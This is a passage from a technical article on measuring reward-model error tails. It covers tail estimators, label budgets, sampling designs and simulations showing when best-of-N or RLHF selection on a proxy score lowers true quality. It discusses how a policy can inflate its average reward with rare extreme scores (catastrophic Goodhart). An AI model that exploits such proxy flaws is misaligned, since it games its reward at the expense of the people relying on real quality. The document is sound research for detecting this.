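(μ_c − μ_w) + (σ_c − σ_w)·√(2 log N).

As N grows, the first term stays fixed while the second grows without limit, so the group with the larger variance eventually has the larger maximum, whatever the means. The share p affects only how soon this happens. If the variances are equal, the second term is zero and the group with the higher mean eventually has the larger maximum, because each maximum varies less and less around its typical value.

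At small N, ranking accuracy determines whether best-of-N sampling helps. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. In the earlier example where right answers have the higher mean but the narrower spread, the right answer scores higher in 91 per cent of such pairs, but best-of-N accuracy eventually falls to 0 as N grows. A benchmark that reports how often a reward model ranks pairs correctly would not reveal this fall.

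Even when right answers have the wider tail, the failure rate falls much more slowly with additional draws than it would with a perfect selector. For normal scores and a ratio r = σ_c/σ_w above 1, Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate after N draws shrinks like N^(−(r² − 1)), apart from factors that vary more slowly. Ignoring those factors, ten times as many draws cuts the failure rate by a factor of 2.8 at r = 1.2. If half of all answers are right, a perfect selector fails on average only once in 1,024 batches of ten.

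An intermediate limit requires closely matched tails. If the scores of both groups follow power laws with the same index and constants c_c and c_w, the probability of success tends to

p·c_c / (p·c_c + (1 − p)·c_w).

With p = 0.5, index 3 and wrong answers spread twice as widely as right ones, this is 1/9.

If the additive description holds, binary labels also let the developer measure the error directly. A wrong answer has V = 0, so its score minus the prompt's constant is the error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above t against t. The plot approaches a straight line for exponential tails, keeps getting steeper for normal ones and flattens for heavy ones. The developer should then check whether the scores of right answers have the same distribution, shifted by b. If not, error depends on value and the plot alone doesn't predict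 what selection will do. Yano and colleagues found that the scores of right and wrong answers had different variances in all six reward models they examined.

Suppose a test mistakenly rejects a share f of right answers and accepts a share g of wrong ones, and that these shares are the same at every score. If a share q of the answers at some score is right, the measured share is g + (1 − f − g)·q. With f = 0.05, the measured share for a flawless reward model levels off at 95 per cent, which could look like the plateau that exponential errors cause. As long as f + g is below 1, such mistakes can't turn a rising curve into a falling one, but mistakes that become more common at high scores can. For example, if 96 per cent of the top-scoring answers are right but half of those use a notation that the test rejects, the measured share is at most about 50 per cent.

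### The curve by rank

The unit problem disappears if the developer uses each output's rank among answers to the same prompt instead of its score. The introduction gave the expected value of best-of-N, V_N, as the integral of Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) over all ranks u from 0 to 1, where Q(u) is the average true value at rank u. This follows because each of the N answers is equally likely to be selected, so V_N is N times the average of the first answer's true value, counted as zero when that answer isn't selected. If the first answer has rank u, each other answer ranks below it with probability u, and all N − 1 do with probability u^(N−1). Averaging Q(u)·u^(N−1) over all ranks and multiplying by N gives the integral.

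Gui and colleagues derive a companion formula for the benefit of one more draw:

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ u^N·(1 − u) dQ(u).

Here u^N is the probability that the first N answers all rank below u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new answer ranks above u. Their product is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the benefit of the hundredth draw depends mostly on the slope of the curve near the 99th percentile. They also prove that best-of-N cannot have more turning points than Q. So if average value rises with rank and then falls, best-of-N has at most one peak, and a developer can stop at the first N where another draw doesn't help.

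A pool of K labelled answers gives an estimate for every N up to K. Sort them by score and write v_j for the label of the j-th lowest. The average result of drawing N of them without replacement and keeping the highest-scoring one is

Σ_(j=N to K) [C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N)]·v_j,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Five answers with labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 in order of score show how this works. The expected accuracy is 40 per cent for N = 1, 50 for N = 2, 40 for N = 3, 20 for N = 4 and 0 for N = 5. One wrong answer at the top is enough to turn the result around. In practice the developer averages over many prompts. This average describes overall performance, but it can have several peaks if easy and hard prompts turn down at different ranks.

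For a simpler summary, Gui and colleagues average Q(u) − E[V] over the top ranks, such as the highest eighth. A negative result means that top-scoring answers are worse on average than answers chosen at random.

### What rescaling changes

A strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves Q(u) and the result of best-of-N unchanged, but it can change whether the score is heavy-tailed. If U is standard normal, e^U is lognormal and heavy-tailed. If U has a Pareto distribution with index 3, log U is exponential with mean 1/3 and therefore light-tailed.

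A straight-line fit can also make a reward model appear to have heavy-tailed error when its only problem is a curved scale. Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the reward model reports U = e^V, which ranks every output perfectly. The best-fitting line for predicting U from V has a slope and intercept of about 1.65. An output with V = 4 gets a score of 54.6, but the line predicts 8.2, so the output seems to have an error of about 46. The residuals have a heavy right tail even though selecting on U is the same as selecting on V.

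Such curvature is plausible when a reward model is trained on comparisons, because they contain little information about the size of large differences. At a score difference of 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 comparisons. Nobody is likely to collect enough data to tell a difference of 10 from one of 20, so the scores of extraordinary answers may not rise in proportion to their true value.

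The scale does matter in RLHF, because the objective contains the average score. In the earlier example with Pareto scores, a policy that occasionally produced scores above a million raised the average from 1.5 to 16.5 with almost no KL divergence. If the developer replaces U with log U, the same policy raises the average by only about 0.00014, although best-of-N would choose the same answers under either score. Capping scores also limits this gain, but only if the cap applies to each output. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the average score instead makes catastrophic Goodhart likely. In the example, if the developer applies a logistic function to each score, the policy gains less than 0.00001. If the developer applies it to the average score instead, the policy raises the reward from 0.82 to almost exactly 1, its upper limit, still with almost no KL divergence.

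The rank curve therefore works well for best-of-N but poorly for RLHF. It also can't be used to answer the original question, because it can't show the tail of either true value or error. Without knowing the tails, the developer has no basis for extending the curve past the highest rank measured.

Q(u) depends on the scale of the gold label. Suppose half the outputs at one rank are worth 1,000 and half are worth 1, while all outputs at another rank are worth 100. The averages are about 500 and 100. If experts instead report the base-10 logarithm of value, the averages are 1.5 and 2, and the second rank looks better. The raw scale is right for a developer who can check many outputs and use the best. The logarithmic scale may suit a developer who has to rely on a single output.

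### Checklist for a gold label

- **Outcome.** The label records the result that matters, such as whether a program works, and its makers don't see the proxy score. If another model supplies the label, people check a sample of the outputs to which both models give very high scores.
- **Range.** Few of the highest-scoring outputs get the top grade. If many do, the experts need an open-ended measure, such as hours saved or money earned. They also need a way to report serious harm.
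- **Unit.** The developer fits a separate constant for each prompt and repeats the tail analysis with every plausible value of b. A heavy tail that disappears within this range is not evidence about the error. Plotting scores against labels shows whether a straight line fits at all.
- **Repeat labels.** Two experts independently label some of the same outputs, including those with the largest apparent errors. The developer compares the tail of their disagreements with the tail of U − G.
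- **Attention.** Experts have enough time and information to find hidden flaws. Planting known flaws in some answers shows how often they succeed.
- **Wrong rejections.** For pass-or-fail labels, someone inspects the high-scoring answers that failed, since a faulty test can imitate a faulty reward model.
- **Purpose.** The average of the label is something the developer wants to increase. If only the order of the scores is trustworthy, the developer reports the rank curve and the largest N it covers, and makes no claim about tails.

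## How many gold labels are needed and which outputs to label

Valid gold labels give the error of every labelled output, but most of those errors reveal little about the tail because tail estimators use only exceedances, the observations above a chosen high threshold. If the threshold is set at the top 1 per cent by error, 2,000 randomly chosen outputs contain only 20 exceedances. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on the number of exceedances, k, and only indirectly on the number of labels.

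### Two estimators of tail shape

Suppose that errors above a threshold t follow a power law with index a. An error that exceeds t then also exceeds t·e^s with probability e^(−as), so log(X/t) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The Hill estimator is the average of these logarithms over the k errors above t:

ξ̂ = (1/k)·Σ log(X_i/t).

The Hill estimator uses the k largest values to estimate the tail shape ξ = 1/a, where a is the tail index. *Asymptotic and finite sample properties of Hill-type estimators* (Kim and Kokoszka, 2022) gives its large-sample standard error as ξ/√k.

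For example, suppose t is 10 and five errors exceed it: 11, 12, 14, 19 and 40. The logarithms of their ratios to 10 are 0.10, 0.18, 0.34, 0.64 and 1.39. The average is 0.53, which corresponds to an index of 1.9. The standard error is 0.24, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 0.07 to 0.99, which corresponds to any index from about 1 to about 15.

A Hill estimate is always positive, because log(X/t) is positive for every error X above t, so it cannot show by itself that a tail is light. For the top 1 per cent of standard normal draws, the estimate averages 0.13, which looks like a power law with an index near 8. The calculated standard error is 0.004 with 1,000 exceedances, and more data would only make this result look more certain. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every error. For the top 1 per cent of exponential errors with mean 1, it averages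 0.18, but adding 10 to all the errors lowers it to 0.06.

The generalized Pareto distribution avoids both problems. It describes the excess y = X − t of the errors above t:

P(X − t > y | X > t) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with index 1/ξ. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ), and if ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite value. For most common distributions, the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises. The developer chooses the ξ and σ that give the observed excesses the highest likelihood. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of the fitted shape as (1 + ξ)/√k, provided ξ is above −1/2.

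This flexibility makes the Pareto fit less precise. At ξ = 1/3, its standard error is four times that of the Hill estimator, so it needs sixteen times as many exceedances for the same precision.

A tail can be heavy even if its fitted shape is 0. The lognormal is heavy-tailed, but its excesses over a threshold approach the exponential form, with ξ = 0, very slowly as the threshold rises. The shape that best matches its tail is about 0.25 at the 99th percentile and still 0.16 at the threshold that only one in a million values exceeds. A developer could therefore mistake a lognormal tail for a power law at the thresholds that ordinary sample sizes allow, and for a light tail at much higher ones.

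Both methods require choosing a threshold. If it is too low, the exceedances include ordinary errors that don't follow the tail's power law, and if it is too high, few exceedances remain. The table shows both problems for Hill estimates from 2,000 labels when the errors have a Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, for which the correct shape is 0.33.

| Errors used | Exceedances | Typical estimate | Standard error |
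|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 200 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Top 1% | 20 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Top 0.1% | 2 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The estimate from the top 10 per cent has a narrow confidence interval that excludes the truth. Statisticians have proposed many rules for choosing the threshold. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) cites bootstrap methods, measures of fit and mixture models that need no threshold. None of these can make up for a lack of exceedances in the sample, so a developer should report the estimate over a range of thresholds.

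### How many exceedances a comparison takes

Suppose a developer wants to test whether the shape is ξ₀ or a larger value ξ₁. The usual requirements are a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting ξ₀ and an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it when ξ₁ is correct. The number of exceedances is then about

k = [(1.645·s₀ + 0.842·s₁)/(ξ₁ − ξ₀)]²,

where s is ξ for the Hill estimator and 1 + ξ for the Pareto fit.

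The Hill estimator needs about 69 exceedances to distinguish index 4 from index 3. The shapes are 1/4 and 1/3, so the formula gives (0.411 + 0.281)/0.083 = 8.3, and the number of exceedances is the square of this. *Estimating long memory in panel random-coefficient AR(1) data* (Leipus, Philippe and colleagues, 2019) uses a test of this kind to decide whether an index is below 2. The test statistic is √k·(â − 2)/â, where â is the estimated index, and replacing 2 with 4 gives the same 69 exceedances. This number relies on a normal approximation, and an exact calculation for power-law errors gives about 73.

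Distinguishing a shape of 0 from 0.1 with the Pareto fit takes about 660 exceedances, since the formula gives ((1.645 + 0.926)/0.1)² ≈ 661. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of the errors, getting that many exceedances takes gold labels on about 66,000 randomly sampled outputs.

These tests compare one estimated shape with a fixed number. Comparing two estimated shapes takes more data because both contain sampling error:

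| Comparison | Exceedances | Random labels, top 5% | Random labels, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error index 4 or 3 (Hill) | 69 | 1,400 | 6,900 |
| Value index 4 and error index 3, both estimated (Hill) | 155 of each | 3,100 | 15,500 |
| Shape 0 or 0.1 (Pareto fit) | 660 | 13,200 | 66,000 |
| Shapes of two models that differ by 0.1 (Pareto fit) | 1,570 for each | 31,400 for each | 157,000 for each |

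The last row is Zhou's calculation, which also uses a two-sided test. Halving the difference to 0.05 quadruples the number of exceedances needed, to about 6,280 for each model.

If reward error and true value follow independent power laws, the result of hard selection depends on whether the gap between their tail indices exceeds 1. When the indices are near 4 and 3, estimating this gap to within 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 380 exceedances each for error and value. If the exceedances are the top 1 per cent, that means labelling about 38,000 random outputs. These numbers are minimums because they assume that the exceedances follow the fitted form exactly.

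### Failures too rare for the sample

No finite sample rules out a failure that begins beyond its largest observation. Gui and colleagues put a limit on the damage from such a failure. Suppose two reward models have the same value-given-score curve by rank, except in the top fraction d of outputs. Their best-of-N results can then differ by at most

(range of V)·(1 − (1 − d)^N) ≤ (range of V)·N·d.

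The factor 1 − (1 − d)^N is the probability that at least one of the N draws falls in the top fraction d. If none does, the two curves give the winner the same expected value. If d is one in a thousand, the difference is at most 1 per cent of the range at N = 10, but it can reach 9.5 per cent at N = 100 and 63 per cent at N = 1,000.

A random sample of n outputs misses the top fraction d with probability (1 − d)^n. This probability falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/d, so a developer needs about 3,000 random labels for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one output from the top thousandth. A developer who finds no failures in 2,000 random labels can conclude only that failures probably make up less than 0.15 per cent of outputs. If the highest-scoring 0.15 per cent of outputs were all failures, they could still change the result of best-of-64 by 9 per cent of the range and the result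 of best-of-1,000 by 78 per cent.

The developer can find such a failure with far fewer labels by scoring the outputs first. Among 3,000 scored outputs, the highest-scoring one has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to the top thousandth, so labelling that one output will probably sample the range of interest. The pool still limits what the developer can find, because nobody has seen outputs that score above its maximum. Gui and colleagues therefore advise developers never to extend a rising best-of-N curve past the size of the pool.

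### Large errors are harder to find than large scores

A developer can sort outputs by score before collecting any gold labels, but calculating an output's error requires its label. In general, the only sure way to find the largest 1 per cent of errors among 100,000 outputs is therefore to label all 100,000. Even an output with an ordinary score could have a large error, if the answer is terrible.

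This difficulty disappears if true value has a lower bound. If V is never below 0, an output's score is at least as large as its error, so labelling every output that scores above t finds every error above t.

### Three ways to spend 2,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 100,000 scored answers to one prompt and can afford 2,000 labels. The developer could choose the answers at random or take the 2,000 with the highest scores. A stratified design combines the two approaches by dividing the answers into groups by score and sampling each group at a different rate:

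| Score group | Answers | Labels | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 500 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Next 4,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 9 |
| Remaining 95,000 | 95,000 | 1,000 | 95 |

Each answer's weight is the inverse of the probability that the design selects it. To estimate a total over all the answers, the developer uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which multiplies each labelled answer's contribution by its weight and adds the results. *Survey schemes for stochastic gradient descent with applications to M-estimation* (2015) explains that this estimator is unbiased and that the selection probabilities can depend on any variable already measured for the whole population. Here that variable is the score.

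The next table gives each design's approximate standard error, in percentage points, when every answer is either right or wrong and half are right at every score.

| Quantity | Random | Highest scores only | Stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers overall | 1.1 | cannot be estimated | 1.5 |
| Accuracy of best-of-64 | 6.4 | 27% of winners come from unlabelled scores | 2.1 |
| Accuracy of best-of-1,000 | 25 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

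Random labelling works well for the overall average but poorly for hard selection, because only about 10 labels fall among the 500 highest scores, which supply more than 99 per cent of the winners at N = 1,000. Labelling only the highest scores is enough at N = 1,000, but at N = 64 more than a quarter of the winners score too low to be labelled. The stratified design is slightly worse than random labelling for the overall average but about three times as precise for best-of-64.

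The highest-scores design gives a correct value-given-score curve over the range it covers, without weights, because choosing answers by score doesn't change the average true value at any given score. But it distorts the relation between value and error. If the true value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables, their correlation among the top 2 per cent of scores is −0.80, because an answer with a small error needs a high value to get into that group, and an answer with a low value needs a large error. A developer who labelled only these answers might wrongly conclude that the reward model makes larger errors on worse answers.

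Labelling only high scores also misses valuable answers that the reward model scores low. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 answers are worth 50, far more than any others, but all of them score in the lower half. The highest-scores design will never find one. Random labelling finds four on average and has a 2 per cent chance of missing them all. The stratified design finds about two, with a 12 per cent chance of missing them all, because it labels fewer low-scoring answers.

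Missing these answers does not harm a forecast of best-of-N with the current reward model, because that model would not select them. But the developer would conclude that true value has no extreme cases, and would not discover that a better reward model could find answers worth 50. A developer who wants to know the tail of true value should therefore reserve a substantial number of labels for outputs with ordinary and low scores.

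The best design for measuring the tail of the error depends on whether true value has a lower bound. Suppose again that each answer is worth 0 or 1, and that half of the 500 highest-scoring answers are wrong. The stratified design then finds at least 250 errors larger than the lowest score in that group, and every error that large is in the group. Random labelling would find about five. With a tail shape of 1/3, the Hill estimator's standard error is about 0.02 under the stratified design and 0.15 under random labelling. The stratified design therefore gives enough exceedances to distinguish a tail index of 4 from 3, which takes 69, but not enough to distinguish a shape of 0 from 0.1, which takes 660.

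### Weights in a tail estimate

If answers in several score groups can have large errors, a tail estimate needs weights. *Tail index estimation based on survey data* (2015) shows by simulation that ignoring how the sample was chosen generally causes a significant bias in the Hill estimator, and corrects the estimator for unequal selection probabilities. Suppose, for example, that the errors have a tail index of 3, high scores come almost entirely from errors, and the chance of labelling an answer is proportional to its score. Large errors are then overrepresented in proportion to their size, and the labelled errors appear to have a tail index of 2.

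Weighting each logarithm in the Hill average removes this bias, but a few large weights can make the estimate very imprecise. Suppose the stratified sample contains 100 large errors with weight 1 and two with weight 95. These represent an estimated 290 large errors in the pool, 190 of which come from just two observations. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 5.

*Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling* (2018) addresses this problem by raising very small selection probabilities to a minimum before calculating the weights. If the minimum were 1/9, the two errors would each count 9 times instead of 95, and the estimated number of large errors would fall from 290 to 118. This stabilizes the estimate by giving less weight to the large errors among ordinary scores. If those errors are the reason for the study, labelling more answers with ordinary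 scores is safer.

The unlabelled scores can also improve precision. *Extreme Value Statistics in Semi-Supervised Models* (Ahmed, Einmahl and Zhou, 2025) combines a small sample of the variable of interest with a much larger sample of a related variable. Its estimators substantially improve on those that use only the small sample, because the two variables tend to be extreme together. For the same purpose, *Variance-reduced extreme value index estimators using control variates in a semi-supervised setting* (Bocquet-Nouaille, Morio and Bobbia, 2025) uses control variates, a standard way to correct an estimate for chance differences between a sample and its population.

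The developer would estimate the tail of the reward model's scores twice, once from 2,000 outputs chosen at random for labelling and once from all 100,000 outputs. If the labelled outputs happen to include unusually many extreme scores, the developer can adjust the estimate of the error's tail to correct for this. If the score-tail and error-tail estimates from labelled samples have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment improves precision about as much as having 2.7 times as many labels. It helps most when error dominates the highest scores, but in that case it does little to improve the estimate of true value's tail.

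### False positives in tail-shape estimates

Zhou tested how easily an apparent difference in tail shape can arise by mistake. The study measured the toxicity of text from four open-weight language models, using up to 30,000 prompts per model and a classifier called Detoxify, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic. It asked whether two models with the same average toxicity could have different tail shapes. Zhou's protocol sets five conditions for such a claim:

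- The two models have the same average toxicity, within a tolerance fixed in advance.
- They also have the same average over the most toxic tenth of their outputs, within another tolerance.
- Each model supplies enough exceedances, at least 500 by default.
- The generalized Pareto distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test for both models.
- Neither estimated shape changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves up or down by two percentiles.

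The difference in shape must then exceed 0.1, and the two confidence intervals must not overlap.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model's internal representation of the prompt seemed to raise the tail shape from 0.69 to 0.97. Each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the difference was about one standard error. With 30,000 prompts, the shapes were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916. Every pilot condition had passed the goodness-of-fit test, so passing that test does not show that the sample is large enough.

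The scale of the scores caused another false result. On the probability scale, the four models had shapes between 0.9 and 1.2 at the 95th percentile, which suggests very heavy tails. When Zhou converted each probability p to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), the shapes at the 99th percentile were between −0.18 and 0, and the Pareto distribution fitted all four models. Zhou attributes the heavy-tailed readings to the upper limit of 1 on probabilities. That limit explains one model's shape near −1 at the 99th percentile, because many of its scores are just below 1, but it doesn't readily explain large positive shapes. A likelier cause is that a small probability is nearly the exponential of its log-odds, and the exponential of a variable with an exponential tail has a power-law tail. After the conversion, the developer is therefore studying the tail of a different quantity.

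The remaining false positive came from the choice of threshold. At the 97th percentile, one pair of models met every requirement except stability and differed in shape by 0.139. No pair did so at the other four thresholds. Zhou rejected the result as unstable, reporting that one model's shape changed by more than 0.05 at both neighbouring thresholds. But Zhou's estimates for that model are 0.008 at the 97th percentile and −0.004 at the 99th, a change of only 0.012, so the rejection can depend only on the 95th.

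The stability condition is also very strict for samples of this size. Even if both models had perfect exponential tails, about half of all pairs would fail it because of chance differences between the estimates at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles. Zhou acknowledges that the tolerance of 0.05 has no theoretical basis.

Zhou concludes that tail shape did not distinguish the four models. The reported comparison uses the 99th percentile, which leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum. With that many exceedances, a standard test would detect a true difference of 0.1 in tail shape only about 23 per cent of the time. Only one pair of models had matching averages, and their tail shapes differed by 0.095. The study therefore gives good evidence that false positives are easy to produce, but does little to show that the models have equal tails.

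In simulations with known shapes, the final two criteria wrongly indicated a difference in at most 4 per cent of trials when none existed. With 1,500 exceedances per model, they detected a true difference of 0.15 in 90 per cent of trials. A true difference of exactly 0.1 met the criteria in at most about 46 per cent of trials, because roughly half the estimates fall below the required 0.1. The simulations did not test the conditions on fit, stability and matching averages.

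When Zhou replaced toxicity with a measure of how improbable each text was under another language model, the Pareto distribution did not fit in any condition. The highest values came from program code, website boilerplate and other odd text. Reward-model errors could have the same problem if several unrelated kinds of failure contribute to the tail. A single fitted distribution would then describe none of them well, so the developer should examine each kind separately.

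Zhou studied the tails of classifier scores without gold labels, so Zhou's protocol cannot be used to separate true value from error. A developer can still apply its precautions to labelled errors by fixing the sample size, scale and range of thresholds before seeing the results.

### When the labels contain noise

Subtracting a noisy gold label from the score leaves X − e, the reward model's error minus the rater's. *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (2023) shows that if every measurement is off by at most some amount, each value in the sorted list is off by at most that same amount. With a threshold of 10 and labels accurate to within 0.5, the Hill estimate can change by at most about 0.1.

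The Hill estimator also converges to the right shape when the noise has no fixed limit, as long as the noise has a lighter tail than the quantity of interest (Kim and Kokoszka, 2020, *Consistency of the Hill Estimator for Time Series Observed with Measurement Errors*). Reliable confidence intervals need stricter conditions. For an exact power law with index a, Kim and Kokoszka's later work requires the noise to have a tail lighter than a power law with index a + 1, and the number of exceedances, k, to grow more slowly than n^(2/(a+2)). For a = 3 and n = 2,000, n^(2/(a+2)) is about 21. This is only a rough guide to k, since the theorem concerns a rate of growth, but a developer with noisy labels should use few exceedances because lower thresholds admit errors that are no larger than the noise.

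Noise also changes which observations exceed the threshold. More observations lie just below a high threshold than just above it, so symmetric noise moves more of them above it than below it. For an exponential tail with mean 0.6 and normal noise with standard deviation 0.4, the number above the threshold rises by about 25 per cent.

Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error*, correct for this in a study of earthquake magnitudes. They model the true magnitudes with a flexible distribution below the threshold and a generalized Pareto distribution above it, joined by a smooth transition. They then calculate how normally distributed noise would spread this distribution and fit the result to the measurements. A measurement below the threshold contributes only the probability of falling there to the likelihood, so the fit depends mainly on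 the tail.

They tested the method on 200 simulated datasets of 2,000 observations, with a true shape of −0.15 and a scale of 0.6. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.4, an ordinary Pareto fit clearly underestimated the shape and overestimated the scale. The new method removed about a quarter of the error that noise added to the shape estimate and half of what it added to the scale estimate. At a noise level of 0.2, it removed 11 per cent and 30 per cent, respectively. At 0.1, it brought no clear benefit, and the ordinary fit estimated the shape slightly better than a fit to the noise-free values did. This reversal could plausibly be due to chance, because the design implies only about 30 true exceedances in each dataset.

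To use this method on X − e, a developer would treat the reward model's error as the true magnitude and the rater's error as the noise. The main simulations assume normal noise that is independent of the true magnitude, so they are weak evidence about how the method handles raters who occasionally make enormous mistakes. Yue and colleagues also warn that the data may not distinguish a change in the noise from a change in the tail if both vary with similar conditions, so they restrict the noise to a plausible range. For gold labels, repeat ratings of the same outputs can supply that range. If those ratings show noise of only about a sixth of the tail's scale, as in the mildest simulation, the developer would gain more from collecting extra exceedances than from modelling the noise.

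## Controlled experiments in which the true value is known

In a simulation, the experimenter sets the true value of every output, so no labelling is needed and the values contain no noise. Gui and colleagues used simulations to test the theory of selection under different error tails. Each of their 162 settings combines one of nine kinds of error, one of three distributions of true value and one of six correlations between value and score, from 0.5 to 0.95. In every setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 outputs and calculated the average true value of the best-of-N winner for 18 values of N up to 512. They counted a downturn only if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in this average from its peak to N = 512 was entirely above zero, with an allowance for having picked the peak from the same data.

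### Heavy-tailed errors that look safe

In the 54 main cells, true value is spread evenly between −√3 and √3, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Average true value kept rising up to N = 512 in all the cells with normal errors, and no cell with Laplace errors had a downturn. Cells with Student errors had a downturn at all six correlations when the degrees of freedom, ν, were 2.5, 3, 4 or 6, but at none when ν was 10 or 30, although in theory all Student distributions belong to the same class.

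The missing downturns come from the slow rate at which such errors take over. At a high score s, the winner's expected advantage over a random output is about (ν + 1)·Var(V)/s. The winning score grows like N^(1/ν), which gives the N^(−1/ν) rate mentioned earlier. (For ν = 3 with half of all answers right, exact calculation agrees with this formula to within about 5 per cent at N = 1,000.)

By N = 512 the factor N^(−1/ν) has fallen to 0.08 for ν = 2.5, but only to 0.81 for ν = 30. With 30 degrees of freedom the decline hasn't even begun, because moderate errors still behave almost like normal ones. Gui and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when it begins. The value-given-score curve turns down where errors reach about √ν times their scale, so N has to be large enough for one error in N to be that large:

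| Degrees of freedom ν | N^(−1/ν) at N = 512 | Rough N at the turn | Downturn by N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.08 | 9 | at all six correlations |
| 3 | 0.13 | 11 | at all six correlations |
| 4 | 0.21 | 17 | at all six correlations |
| 6 | 0.35 | 40 | at all six correlations |
| 10 | 0.54 | 200 | at none |
| 30 | 0.81 | 330,000 | at none |

The rule assumes that errors are large compared with the differences in true value. With a more accurate proxy, true value peaks at a larger N and falls less afterward. For ν = 2.5, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and reduced the fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of true value. For ν = 6 and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at N = 128 and the fall was only 0.018 standard deviations.

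The distribution of true value matters as well. Gui and colleagues found 24 downturns when true value was evenly spread, 28 when it was 0 or 1, and 17 when it was normal. Theory predicts an eventual downturn in all 108 cells with Student errors, so at least 39 of them looked safe at N = 512. The missing downturns lie beyond the largest N in the experiment, so perfect labels and 20,000 repetitions did not reveal them.

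### Light-tailed errors that fail

Gui and colleagues also simulated 12 cells in which the error is normally distributed at every level of true value, but its spread depends on the level. In six of them, the spread is 7.4 times as large for the worst outputs as for the best, and in the other six the reverse is true.

When the best outputs had the widest errors, average true value was highest at N = 512 in all six cells. When the worst outputs had the widest errors, it peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32 in the four cells with correlations from 0.5 to 0.8, and then fell. The largest fall was 1.94. Since no output is worth more than 1.73, hard selection in that cell ended up worse than random choice. In the cell with a correlation of 0.8, average true value fell by 0.60 even though the score ranked 82.8 per cent of pairs correctly.

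In these cells the error has a light tail overall and true value is bounded, so a developer who measured only the two tails would find nothing wrong. An error spread that changes with true value is harmful when bad outputs have wider errors than good ones. In another group of cells, the error was proportional to true value, so the worst and best outputs were equally noisy. Average true value kept rising there when true value was uniformly or normally distributed, because the best outputs start with higher true value.

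Yano and colleagues tested the same idea on simulated tasks in which 5 to 50 per cent of answers were right, and the scores of right and wrong answers each followed a normal distribution. They varied which group had the higher mean and which had the wider spread. Accuracy rose steadily with N when right answers had both the higher mean and the wider spread, and fell steadily when wrong answers did. It rose and then fell when right answers had the higher mean but the narrower spread, and fell and then rose when they had the lower mean but the wider spread. All four results match the theory. However, the simulated scores were drawn from the distributions the theory assumes, so the test checks the theory's large-N approximations but not whether real scores are normal.

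Yano and colleagues also report that their formula for the turning point agrees with the best N in these simulations. That agreement must depend on the parameters. In the earlier example where right answers have the higher mean but the narrower spread, the formula gives N = 90. Direct calculation puts the best N at about 10, where accuracy is 87 per cent, and by N = 90 accuracy has dropped to 79 per cent.

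### A recommender that misjudges its user

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's recommender simulation, the error comes from a wrong assumption about the user rather than from a chosen distribution. An algorithm shows a user 100 items, each represented by a number, and after each one the user asks for a higher or lower number. The user's preference starts at 0.2 but drifts toward the items already shown. The user's satisfaction with each item is 1/(0.00001 + D²), where D is the distance between the item and the user's current preference.

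The proxy and the true value use the same formula, but the proxy sets the user's resistance to drift at 50, while the real user's resistance is 5. The algorithm's only setting is the size of its steps from one item to the next.

Across the 100,000 settings, the proxy and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting with the highest proxy score had a true score of only 986, while the best setting had a true score of 56,539. Their step sizes were 0.19 and 0.31, so the setting with the highest proxy score was not an unusual one. Choosing it therefore lost nearly all of the achievable true score, despite a correlation that most people would consider good.

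El-Mhamdi and Hoang observe that the errors look heavy-tailed, but warn against treating such a simple example as compelling evidence of what happens in practice. The proxy and the true value are also both functions of the same step size, so there is no reason to expect the error to be independent of the value. The theorems about independent errors therefore can't explain the result by themselves.

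### The same answers with different inputs

Simulated errors may not resemble those of a trained network, so Gui and colleagues ran a second experiment with real reward models and controlled the models' input. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500. A program extracted each answer's final result, which should appear in a box, and compared it with the answer key. The answers and their marks stayed fixed, so any change in the best-of-N curve had to come from the reward models' scores.

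Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once alone. Gui and colleagues repeated this on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, which makes 16 conditions in all. Accuracy had a clear downturn in only one condition, when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored the MATH answers alone. It peaked at N = 4 and fell by 0.0597 by N = 256 (interval 0.0316 to 0.0878). When the same model scored those answers with the questions included, accuracy peaked at N = 64 and showed no clear fall.

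It would be natural to conclude that the model failed because it didn't know what the question was. Two control conditions tested this. In one, the words "[Question omitted]" replaced the question. In the other, every answer came with the question from a different problem. Neither produced a clear fall:

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Pairs ranked correctly | Accuracy of top 1% minus average | Boxed results in top 1% minus the rest | Best N | Fall by N = 256 (95% interval) |
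|---|---|---|---|---|---|
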